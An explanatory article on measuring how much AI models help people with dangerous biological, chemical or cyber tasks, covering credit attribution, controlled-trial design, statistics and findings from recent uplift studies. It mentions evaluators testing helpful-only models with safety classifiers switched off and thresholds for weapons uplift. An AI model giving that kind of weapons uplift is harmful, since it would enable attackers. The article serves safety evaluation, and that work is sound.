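# How to measure an AI model's share in a dangerous result reached with a human

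## What it means to divide credit between a person and a model

AI models can help people do dangerous things that they could not do alone, such as attacking a computer system or doing laboratory work that might yield a weapon. Developers of the most capable models, and now some governments, tie safety rules to how much of this help a model gives, so someone has to measure it. This is difficult because the person and the model produce the result together. Many of the available methods come from epidemiology, law and philosophy, where people studied joint causes long before AI.

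Suppose a student with no laboratory training completes a hazardous procedure after some weeks, with a language model to consult, and would probably have failed alone. Dividing the credit means determining how much of the student's success came from the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting safe tasks that stand in for hazardous virology. They were randomly assigned access to either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Only four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them finished the core sequence of tasks.

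### Three questions about one success

The question of how much the model contributed to the student's success can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them without noticing.

One way to divide credit is to measure the model's uplift, which is how much more people of a given kind, such as students like this one, achieve with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of participants with models completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, so the trial found no uplift on that measure. Uplift can be zero or negative, although the word suggests a gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore prefers the term "treatment effect". It also records how loosely organisations use "uplift".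 The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, for changes between one version of a model and the next.

A different question is whether the model was necessary for this one success, meaning that this student would have failed in these weeks without it. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain the difference with a headache. Ann can decide whether to take an aspirin by looking at a large trial in which 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without. But if she takes the aspirin and her headache goes away, the trial can't settle whether the aspirin was the cause, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) states more generally that even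 the best possible evidence about a treatment's effects is usually not enough to determine exactly the probability that the treatment caused a given outcome.

A model can be decisive for a particular person even when its average effect is near zero. In the laboratory trial, one of the four novices who finished with a model might have succeeded entirely because of a model's answer, while a wrong answer might have stopped someone else in the same group who would otherwise have finished. These two effects would cancel out in the group averages.

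The remaining question is what fraction of the result belongs to the model. Answering it assumes that the result can be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Showing that the model was necessary doesn't establish this, because the person may have been necessary too. Dawid and colleagues describe a man with lung cancer who smoked for twenty years beside a polluted road. They advise calling the smoking "a cause" of the cancer, never "the cause", because the road may be a cause too. The probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than 1, so they can't be treated as shares.

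None of the three questions is about blame. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on collaboration between people and AI, argues that a record of who contributed what can be evidence about accountability but cannot establish who is responsible when harm follows.

### Four success rates

An example with invented numbers shows what causes the problem with shares. Suppose many people attempt a task, and the success rate depends on who is working on it.

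| Who works on the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| The person alone | 10% |
| The model alone | 20% |
| The person and the model together | 60% |

If the person starts alone, adding the model raises the rate from 10% to 60%, so the model adds 50 percentage points. If the model starts alone, adding the person raises the rate from 20% to 60%, so the person adds 40. Each figure is a marginal contribution, the amount a participant adds to a given set of others who are already present. This amount depends on who those others are, and the same model adds only 20 points when it joins nobody.

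Both calculations are correct. Yet 50 and 40 make 90, and there are only 60 points to share.

The model succeeds alone 20% of the time and the person 10%, so their solo rates add up to 30%. (Two independent attempts would produce at least one success slightly less often, 28% of the time, because both would sometimes succeed.) Together they succeed 60% of the time, so 30 points depend on having both. The model's contribution of 50 points is the 20 it achieves alone plus this joint gain of 30, and the person's 40 points are 10 plus the same 30. The two contributions add up to 90 points, 30 more than the pair's success rate, because adding them counts the joint gain twice.

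One could give all of those 30 points to the model, on the ground that the person was there first and the model made the difference. The model then has 50 of the 60 points and the person has 10. One could also give them all to the person, on the ground that the model was already available to anyone and the person's effort turned it into a result. That leaves the model with 20 and the person with 40. The Shapley value, which divides the joint gain evenly between two participants, gives the model 35 and the person 25. Dividing the gain in proportion to the solo rates gives the model 40 and the person 20. All of these splits fit the data, and the model's share ranges from a third to five sixths. Even a trial with a million participants would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the lack of a rule for dividing the gain rather than from the sample.

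In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinting a 1974 article), the geneticist Richard Lewontin uses two men building a wall to explain the difficulty of dividing credit between genes and environment. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. A novice working with a model is usually closer to the second pair. The model supplies explanations and suggestions, while the person does the physical work and judges what is on the bench, and these contributions have no common unit.

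Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how much disease would disappear if an exposure were removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that these estimates, made for one exposure at a time, usually sum to more than 100%. A heart attack that required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol is counted in full for each. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids this by assigning weights to combinations of causes, so that the weights sum to 100%. The same method would assign 10 points to the person, 20 to the model and 30 to the pair in the invented example, but it would not divide the pair's 30 points into individual shares.

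The same data can give very different shares of responsibility depending on the rule used to divide it. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) start from four observed rates of lung cancer: 0.12% among workers with neither exposure, 0.95% among smokers, 0.67% among workers exposed to asbestos, and 4.51% among workers with both. Removing smoking lowers the last rate by 85%, and removing asbestos lowers it by 79%. These reductions total 164%, so they can't be used directly as shares. Luo and colleagues then apply four rules to a worker who had both exposures and developed the disease. Smoking's share is about 52% under a rule that splits joint effects evenly, 33% under one that reserves more for the worker's own vulnerability, 41% under one weighted against the employer, and 62% under one weighted against smoking.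 They treat the choice of rule as a matter for the legal or practical setting and leave open how to make it.

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything here to measure. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that causation in a single case does not come in degrees, and that the rival measures of "how much" measure other things. In its example, lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire. Oxygen is the bigger cause if we measure how much the fire needed each one, because a careless smoker was nearby and might have started a fire without the lightning. The lightning is bigger if we measure how close each came to guaranteeing a fire, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. With the four success rates above, the choice between these two measures decides whether the model outweighs the person by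 50 to 40 or by 20 to 10.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) disagree. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, they draw on a large psychological literature to argue that people do think about single causes in degrees, and that the degrees are useful to science. Even if they are right, anyone who reports a share still has to name the measure used to calculate it, and this matters more for the share than for the other two quantities. Baron and colleagues find it plausible that one cause can be stronger than another across a population, so their objection doesn't apply to uplift, which is the safest of the three quantities to report.

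In the invented numbers, the person and the model each improve on the other, but this doesn't always happen in practice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that models working alone often did even better. When that happens, the model's marginal contribution is large and the novice's is negative.

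### What "without the model" means

The figure of 50 points also depends on the baseline, which is the tools and knowledge the person is assumed to have without the model. This baseline is hard to choose. Dawid and colleagues note that if Ann had not taken her two aspirins, she might have taken three, or paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and that the question about the aspirin has no precise meaning until someone picks the alternative. Similarly, a would-be attacker without the newest model might have a library, a search engine or last year's model.

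Suppose that the 10% in the example came from people with textbooks only, and that people with a search engine succeed 25% of the time. Success with the model is still 60%, but the uplift difference, which is performance with the model minus performance without it, falls from 50 points to 35. The uplift ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it, falls from 6 to 2.4. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that people working without AI should keep their search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, because removing them makes unassisted people look weaker than they are. "Baseline" is also commonly used for a participant's own score before the trial begins. That score can't replace the comparison with people working without the model, because a participant who improves over eight weeks may have improved through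 practice alone.

Public models refuse many hazardous requests, and in a table of scores a refusal looks the same as a lack of knowledge. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full capability therefore often test a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers may also run separate filters, called safety classifiers, around a model, and Hong and colleagues used models with these switched off. Results from such tests show what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed, and they usually overstate what an ordinary user gets from the public product.

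### Why safety policy took up the question

A model can produce alarming text without adding to the danger. If it repeats what a search engine already gives, a person who had a 10% chance of success still has a 10% chance. Another model, whose answers look no worse, might correct a beginner's mistakes until that person can succeed. Reading the answers does not reliably distinguish the two cases. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely compare the results with what the same people could do using conventional tools. They single out the extreme case of a user who had no chance beforehand, where the uplift ratio is infinite because its denominator is zero. They would treat that as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

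Biology has received most of the attention, partly because its materials are hard to control. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts biological threats with nuclear weapons, whose fissile material governments can guard. Biological threats start from materials abundant in nature, so protection depends more on the difficulty of the work. The study also stresses the wide gap between describing a dangerous design with an AI system's help and carrying it out in a laboratory, especially for people without training. If models close that gap, much of this protection is lost.

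Developers have turned this worry into capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy matched capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

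The resulting judgements can be close. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. The company called this second decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Such actors start from a much higher baseline than the student in the laboratory, so even a careful measurement made on beginners does not transfer to them.

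## Designing a controlled trial of a model's contribution

Measuring uplift well mostly requires a fair comparison between people who have a model and similar people who don't. The standard tool is the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. Each group is called an arm, and the group without the model is the control arm.

Researchers took the controlled trial from medicine, and it needs some adapting for AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of this kind, which had a median of 110 participants. They sort the problems into nine kinds, four of which arise before anyone starts the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines, which amount to five questions: whether the outcome measures the ability that matters, whether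 the model caused the difference, whether the result would hold for other people and tasks, whether the numbers support the claim, and whether outsiders can check it. Most of the guidelines come from older fields such as medicine and psychology, and nobody has yet tested whether AI trials that follow them turn out better.

### Participants and the baseline

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a trial, so they recruit stand-ins and have to decide which traits matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that asked non-specialists to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which nobody carried out. Eligibility depended on the type of weapon. For the chemical and biological tasks, participants needed at least one completed college-level course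 in the subject but could not have completed a major or minor in it. The radiological task had similar limits. The nuclear task, which concerned smuggling rather than construction, had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

The floor excludes people who Gupta and colleagues think could not turn a model's instructions into action. This assumes part of what might be tested in a trial, because a better model could make a complete beginner capable. The better of their two reasons for the ceiling is that safety policies are concerned with people whom a model would newly enable. They also argue that including experts, who can already do the work, would inflate the measured effect. In a randomised trial, experts would probably shrink the average effect instead, because they would be spread across both arms and have little left to gain from the model.

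Strict limits on who can take part make recruitment expensive. The Amazon study invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. Using whoever is at hand is cheaper, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many attackers. Colleagues may also help one another, which distorts the measurement of what individuals can do. If the control arm does far better than the intended population plausibly could, the sample probably doesn't represent that population.

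Designers must next decide what the control arm may use. Most trials allow the ordinary internet. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues let the control arm use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and read discussion forums without posting. They blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask outsiders for help. Other studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave control participants access to human experts or other software.

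A comparison with the bare internet measures everything that models contribute, while a comparison with last year's model measures only what the newest one adds. Some developers try to reproduce the internet of 2023 to keep AI out of the control arm. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this is hard, because search engines now include AI and AI wrote much of the text online. A control arm without any AI also represents a situation that few real attackers are in. It is still the right choice for measuring AI's total contribution, but a poor one for deciding whether to release one more model.

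### The task and the measure of success

Testing the dangerous task itself would be unethical, so a trial needs a proxy task, a safe task used in its place. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot with ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists five properties of a good proxy task in order of importance. It should be safe, even if a beginner makes mistakes. It should be "resolving", meaning that very few people can do it without the model. It should represent something a plausible attacker would need to do. It should come in segments, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. Its results should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion. The pilot's own task was not resolving enough, since three of the five control participants eventually completed it, although staff had helped people who got stuck.

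Representativeness is the hardest property to achieve. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that they must choose between following a whole route to a weapon and studying one step in depth. Many thought that planning on paper was a very doubtful proxy for real danger. The Amazon study depends entirely on written plans, and Gupta and colleagues accept that ratings of such plans are projections. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants a working laboratory, described each goal only in outline, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their trial was much closer to the real problem, but it took eight weeks and, according to METR, a research organisation that helped run it, cost $1.9 million.

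Task materials can also include the help that the trial is meant to measure. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that documented the underlying method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced what a model could add.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies statistically. Researchers would describe many tasks along common dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and accept a proxy only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks. The proposed standard is an R² above 0.25, a low bar that could leave almost three quarters of the variation in the other task's results unexplained. Researchers also cannot check a proxy against the dangerous task, only against other safe ones. Even a good proxy covers only one route, and one of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't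 rule out uplift on others.

Defining success involves a similar choice. Policymakers care about whether people complete the whole task, but when few do, the trial yields very little information. Counting intermediate steps yields more. Hong and colleagues used completion of the three core tasks as the primary outcome and progress through 22 smaller steps as a supplement. However, progress through steps may never turn into capability, because someone who gets through eight steps out of ten faster than before still hasn't produced the final result.

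*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to name one primary outcome, and the smallest effect that would matter in practice, before collecting data. Otherwise they may be tempted to report whichever outcome looks most interesting. It also helps to test the measure first, because a measure that everything passes is useless. One of the Amazon study's secondary criteria counted a conversation with the model as technical instruction if a reply contained a keyword from each of two lists. For every kind of weapon, at least 96% of the plans written with the model met this criterion, so it couldn't distinguish one kind from another.

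### Arms, assignment and scoring

Two arms, the person alone and the person with the model, are enough to measure uplift, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue for adding a third in which the model works alone. This arm lets researchers also calculate synergy, the amount by which the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone. With the invented success rates of 10% for the person, 20% for the model and 60% for the pair, synergy is 40 percentage points. The model-alone arm also helps reveal cases where the person merely passed on the model's answer. The design best suits written and computer-based tasks. A bench task has no simple model-alone arm because a language model can't handle laboratory equipment by itself.

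Gupta and colleagues used three groups to measure two kinds of uplift. One group wrote plans on a single day with only a search engine, and another wrote them on a single day with the model. The crossover group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Generative uplift is the gain from using a model to make a plan from scratch, which the study measured by comparing the model group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using a model to improve an existing plan, which the study measured by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

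The distinction is useful, because a model might be good at correcting a plan and poor at starting one. But nobody in the study revised a plan without the model, so the revisionist measurement includes whatever four more hours of work would have achieved anyway. Suppose the average score rises from 4 to 5.5 out of 10 after revision with the model, and that revision with a search engine would have raised it to 5. The model's contribution is then half a point, but the before-and-after comparison gives one and a half. Adding a fourth group that revises without the model would fix this.

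When participants may differ greatly in skill, chance can put more of the skilled ones in one arm. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends measuring their knowledge of the subject and experience with AI beforehand, then randomising separately within each level. Alternatively, each person can work under both conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten participants, who alternated between working with and without models on successive tasks. This design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. The danger is carry-over, since someone who learns a technique from a model on one task can still use it on the next task without the model.

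The main analysis should keep all participants in the arms to which they were randomly assigned, including those who drop out or ignore the rules (intention-to-treat analysis). In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not completing the tasks. Excluding them could have made the groups no longer comparable, because people who give up without a model may differ from people who give up with one.

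Scorers should not know which arm produced the work. In the Amazon study, at least four specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me". Another specialist scored the plan if two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. A scorer who knows how language models write could still guess the arm, a problem that laboratory measurements avoid.

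The specialists also rated each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This keeps one bad stage from lowering the scores of the rest, but good stage scores can make the whole plan look more likely to work than it is. A plan with five stages, each 80% likely to work if the previous ones do, has only a 33% chance of working from start to finish. The study therefore included separate ratings of the complete plan.

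### Problems that come with AI

A model can change while a trial is running. Of the nine kinds of problem in their interviews, Paskov and colleagues class only this one as having little or no precedent in other trials. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, though its name had stayed the same. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result applies to a changing product rather than one model. If participants start at different times, some get a different treatment from others. Developers can prevent both problems by guaranteeing access to a fixed version. Even then, new models can come out before the trial ends. METR counted four new frontier models released during the laboratory trial, and Zhang and colleagues added a new model to theirs halfway through.

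If people in the control arm secretly use a model, the trial makes the model look safer than it is. This is a bigger risk than in a drug trial, where control patients usually can't get the drug, because anyone with a phone can get a language model. In the earlier invented example, suppose that one control participant in five secretly uses a model and gains as much from it as the treatment arm does. The control arm's success rate is then 20% instead of 10%, so the measured difference falls from 50 points to 40 and the ratio falls from 6 to 3.

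Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network, and asked about outside use at the end. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Search engines can also write AI summaries, so Zhang and colleagues had the control participants use a search mode without them. They couldn't rule out other AI use, but most participants doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for success, so they had little reason to cheat. Real attackers are highly motivated, though, and bonuses that would imitate their motivation also reward cheating. Practitioners suggested an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay.

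Unskilled prompting also hides what a model could do. According to METR, 40% of participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. Training can reduce the problem, but training only the treatment arm may also teach it some biology. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone four hours of training before randomisation. The right amount of training depends on the question. One practitioner complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few more years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model that will stay in use for years needs to know both.

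Refusals raise a similar issue. A trial can legitimately use either the public product or a helpful-only version, but its results are nearly impossible to interpret if readers don't know which one was used.

Participants, unlike scorers, know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and no convincing placebo exists. Those with a model may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without one may get discouraged. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features disabled for one, and recording how long people work. The Amazon study gave its model a false name, which hid who developed it but not that it was AI. Paskov and colleagues observe that researchers can treat expectations either as a distortion or as part of how people use AI. The second view seems reasonable for a safety decision, since an attacker would also know they were using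 a model and might gain confidence from it.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Besides the uplift difference and the uplift ratio, researchers can compare two success rates with an odds ratio. They first convert each rate into odds by dividing successes by failures. A success rate of 60% gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a rate of 10% gives odds of 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 13.5.

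| Success without and with the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 4 points | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10% and 60% | 50 points | 6 | 13.5 |
| 60% and 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0% and 5% | 5 points | Infinite | Infinite |

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks with different measures. But in the table it makes a rise from 1% to 5% look more serious than a rise from 60% to 90%, although the second produces more than seven times as many additional successes per hundred attempts. The baseline also limits how high the ratio can go. A group that already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by a factor of more than 1.67. Finally, the ratio only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. A rise from 2 to 4 on a quality scale from 0 to 10 gives a ratio of 2, but if the scale is renumbered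 from 1 to 11, the same answers score 3 and 5 and the ratio falls to 1.67.

The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it fits naturally into the statistical models that researchers use to adjust for participants' skills. But people easily misread it as the number of times as likely success becomes. In the row of the table where the odds ratio is 13.5, success is only six times as likely. For judging danger, the difference between the success rates is usually the most informative of the three measures, since multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successes. It is safest to report both success rates, because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

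The ratio grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero, so the last row of the table shows it as infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made a previously incapable person capable. This is sound if the true baseline is zero, but in a small trial the control group can easily have no successes by chance, even when the true baseline is above zero.

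If a trial flags a model whenever somebody succeeds with it and nobody succeeds without it, it can flag a model that makes no difference. Suppose 6.6% of novices can complete the task unaided. With ten people in each arm, there is a 51% chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds and a 49% chance that somebody in the other arm does, so a quarter of such trials would flag a useless model. With 76 people in each arm, fewer than 1% would. But if only 1% of novices can complete the task, a quarter of trials would flag a useless model even with 76 people in each arm.

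The advice to choose "resolving" tasks makes this worse. Almost nobody in the control arm can complete such tasks, so a zero baseline is partly a result of the trial's design. The flag also treats a rise from zero to 1% the same as a rise from zero to 90%. It is therefore a useful reason to look more closely, but it is not safe to treat as a finding. A better test would be whether the difference, after allowing for chance, exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

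### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it should be able to detect and the error rates the researchers will accept. When there is no real difference, a two-sided 5% test gives a false positive, in either direction, in one trial out of twenty. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and 80% is a common target.

For two arms of equal size, with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of people per arm is:

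n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between the arms. The control arm in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks 6.6% of the time. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would require 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per arm. Detecting a fivefold rise to 33% would require about 32 per arm.

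Those numbers differ so much mostly because the formula squares its last term, the rise in percentage points, and a fivefold rise is four times as many points as a doubling. The figure of 32 is slightly low, because the control arm would have only about two successes, and a common correction for small numbers raises the requirement to about 42. With 76 people per arm, roughly the size of the laboratory trial, the formula gives 80% power only if the success rate rises to about 22%, more than triple the starting rate.

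Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, which in their example is a fivefold rise. *Principles and Guidelines* gives more weight to the risk that false findings will set precedents in a young field, and asks for a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims. Either requirement increases the number of participants a trial needs.

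| Standard | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test, 80% power | 318 | 32 |
| 5% test, 95% power | 526 | 53 |
| 0.5% test, 80% power | 539 | 54 |
| 0.5% test, 95% power | 802 | 81 |

The same disagreement arises when a trial has many outcomes. The Amazon study required a gain to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would have to be significant at 0.25%, and the trial would need nearly twice as many people for the same power. The study also required the gain to be at least a tenth of the scale and to appear in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. These rules make false alarms rare, but a model that greatly helps people start a plan and does little to improve an existing one would be judged safe.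 For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using lenient corrections and reporting the uncorrected results alongside. Their position is more persuasive when a positive result leads only to more testing than when it would keep a useful model off the market.

### Showing that a model adds little

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the model is harmless, because a small trial can easily miss a large effect. With five people per arm, a model that raised the success rate from 10% to 60% would fail to produce a significant difference more than three times in four. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large and checks whether the data contradict it. Before the trial, researchers choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant, such as ten percentage points. They then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual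 version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gain above the limit and one against an equally large loss. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. A safety decision mainly needs the test against a large gain.

In the laboratory trial, the treatment arm's success rate was 1.4 percentage points below the control arm's, with an approximate 90% interval for the difference of −8 to +5 points. The data rule out a gain of ten points but not one of three. They also don't rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the 95% interval that Hong and colleagues report for the ratio extends to 2.62. These findings are consistent because the control arm's true success rate is uncertain, and if it is 3%, doubling it adds only three points.

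The verdict depends on the limit and on whether researchers express it as a difference or a ratio, so they need to settle both before seeing the data. Tighter limits require more participants. If the baseline is 6.6% and the model adds nothing, a trial needs about 305 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five percentage points.

### The case for description over power

The Los Alamos team rejects much of this reasoning. After running its pilot, it concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. The team prefers a detailed record of how people use a model, including the number and type of mistakes they make at each stage. In early sessions, for example, it noticed that the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that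 had none. Errors like this suggest where a model's help fails and where a safeguard might work, and a success rate would not reveal them. The team adds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

One rule of thumb for sample size is to divide one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, and put about that many people in the treatment arm. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people. The aim is to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time, but 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing even one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

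People vary widely, so larger trials with random assignment are needed to keep differences between them from looking like effects of the model. The pilot shows the risk of a small trial. On the first attempt, three of five people with the model finished, against one of five without it. If the model had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in four. Even a reliable success rate for one model is a poor guide to the next unless somebody knows why the first one helped.

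The claim about regulators is also out of date, because developers now make yes-or-no decisions about capability thresholds. METR argues that the larger laboratory trial was valuable partly because it measured how often novices succeed unaided. Experts had disagreed widely about that figure, and description alone could not have settled the disagreement.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the main outcome, and using them to explain it. Hong and colleagues did much of this. In their transcripts, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for one task and frequently suggested the wrong materials for another, which helps explain a result that the success rates alone could not.

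## What the trials have found

In the largest public laboratory trial, models made no detectable difference to how many novices finished a long piece of work. In a computer-based study that offered several of the same models, they roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly. Results from trials of attack planning and computer hacking have mostly fallen between these two. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as success. So far, models have helped people make progress on hard work more than they have helped them finish it.

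### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues admitted only people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. There was good reason to expect models to help them a lot. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the arm with models would finish the core tasks.

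The success rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, which gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is consistent with models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports "some confidence" based on the result that there was no large effect. The data rule out the gain of 15 percentage points that forecasters expected, but not the ratio of 2.25 that the same forecast implies.

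Participants did better with models on one of the three core tasks, cell culture, which meant keeping a population of cells alive and growing through several transfers. With models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without them. The p-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and would have been closer to 0.1 on a two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference on the same one-sided test. That comparison leaves out 13 people from the arm with models and 12 from the other. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

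So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues decided, after seeing the results, to pool all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence. The same calculation gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all.

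The most consistent sign of a benefit is in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the arm with models had a higher completion rate than the internet-only arm on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. An analysis that allows for the order of the steps put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The internet-only arm did better only on the last step of molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA.

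The Los Alamos pilot found a difference in the same direction, but its groups were too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* compared five employees who had OpenAI's o1 with five who had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it succeeded at the first attempt. The difference arose over the first two days, and everyone who reached the third day finished. After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five people in the control group succeeded in total, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. In a group of five, that discrepancy changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

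The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has also run laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. That conclusion doesn't measure the uplift, which depends on how many would have succeeded without a model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five people completed the core tasks without one.

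### Novices on written and computer-based tasks

Models helped novices much more in the study by Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The study had 57 participants and used eight benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, usually completed one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

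Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the 95% interval they attach (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio and the number fits the two accuracy figures better that way. Dividing one accuracy by the other gives an uplift ratio of about 3.4, which is still a large gain. But much of the evidence comes from ten people answering many questions, so it is better evidence about those questions than about how novices differ from one another.

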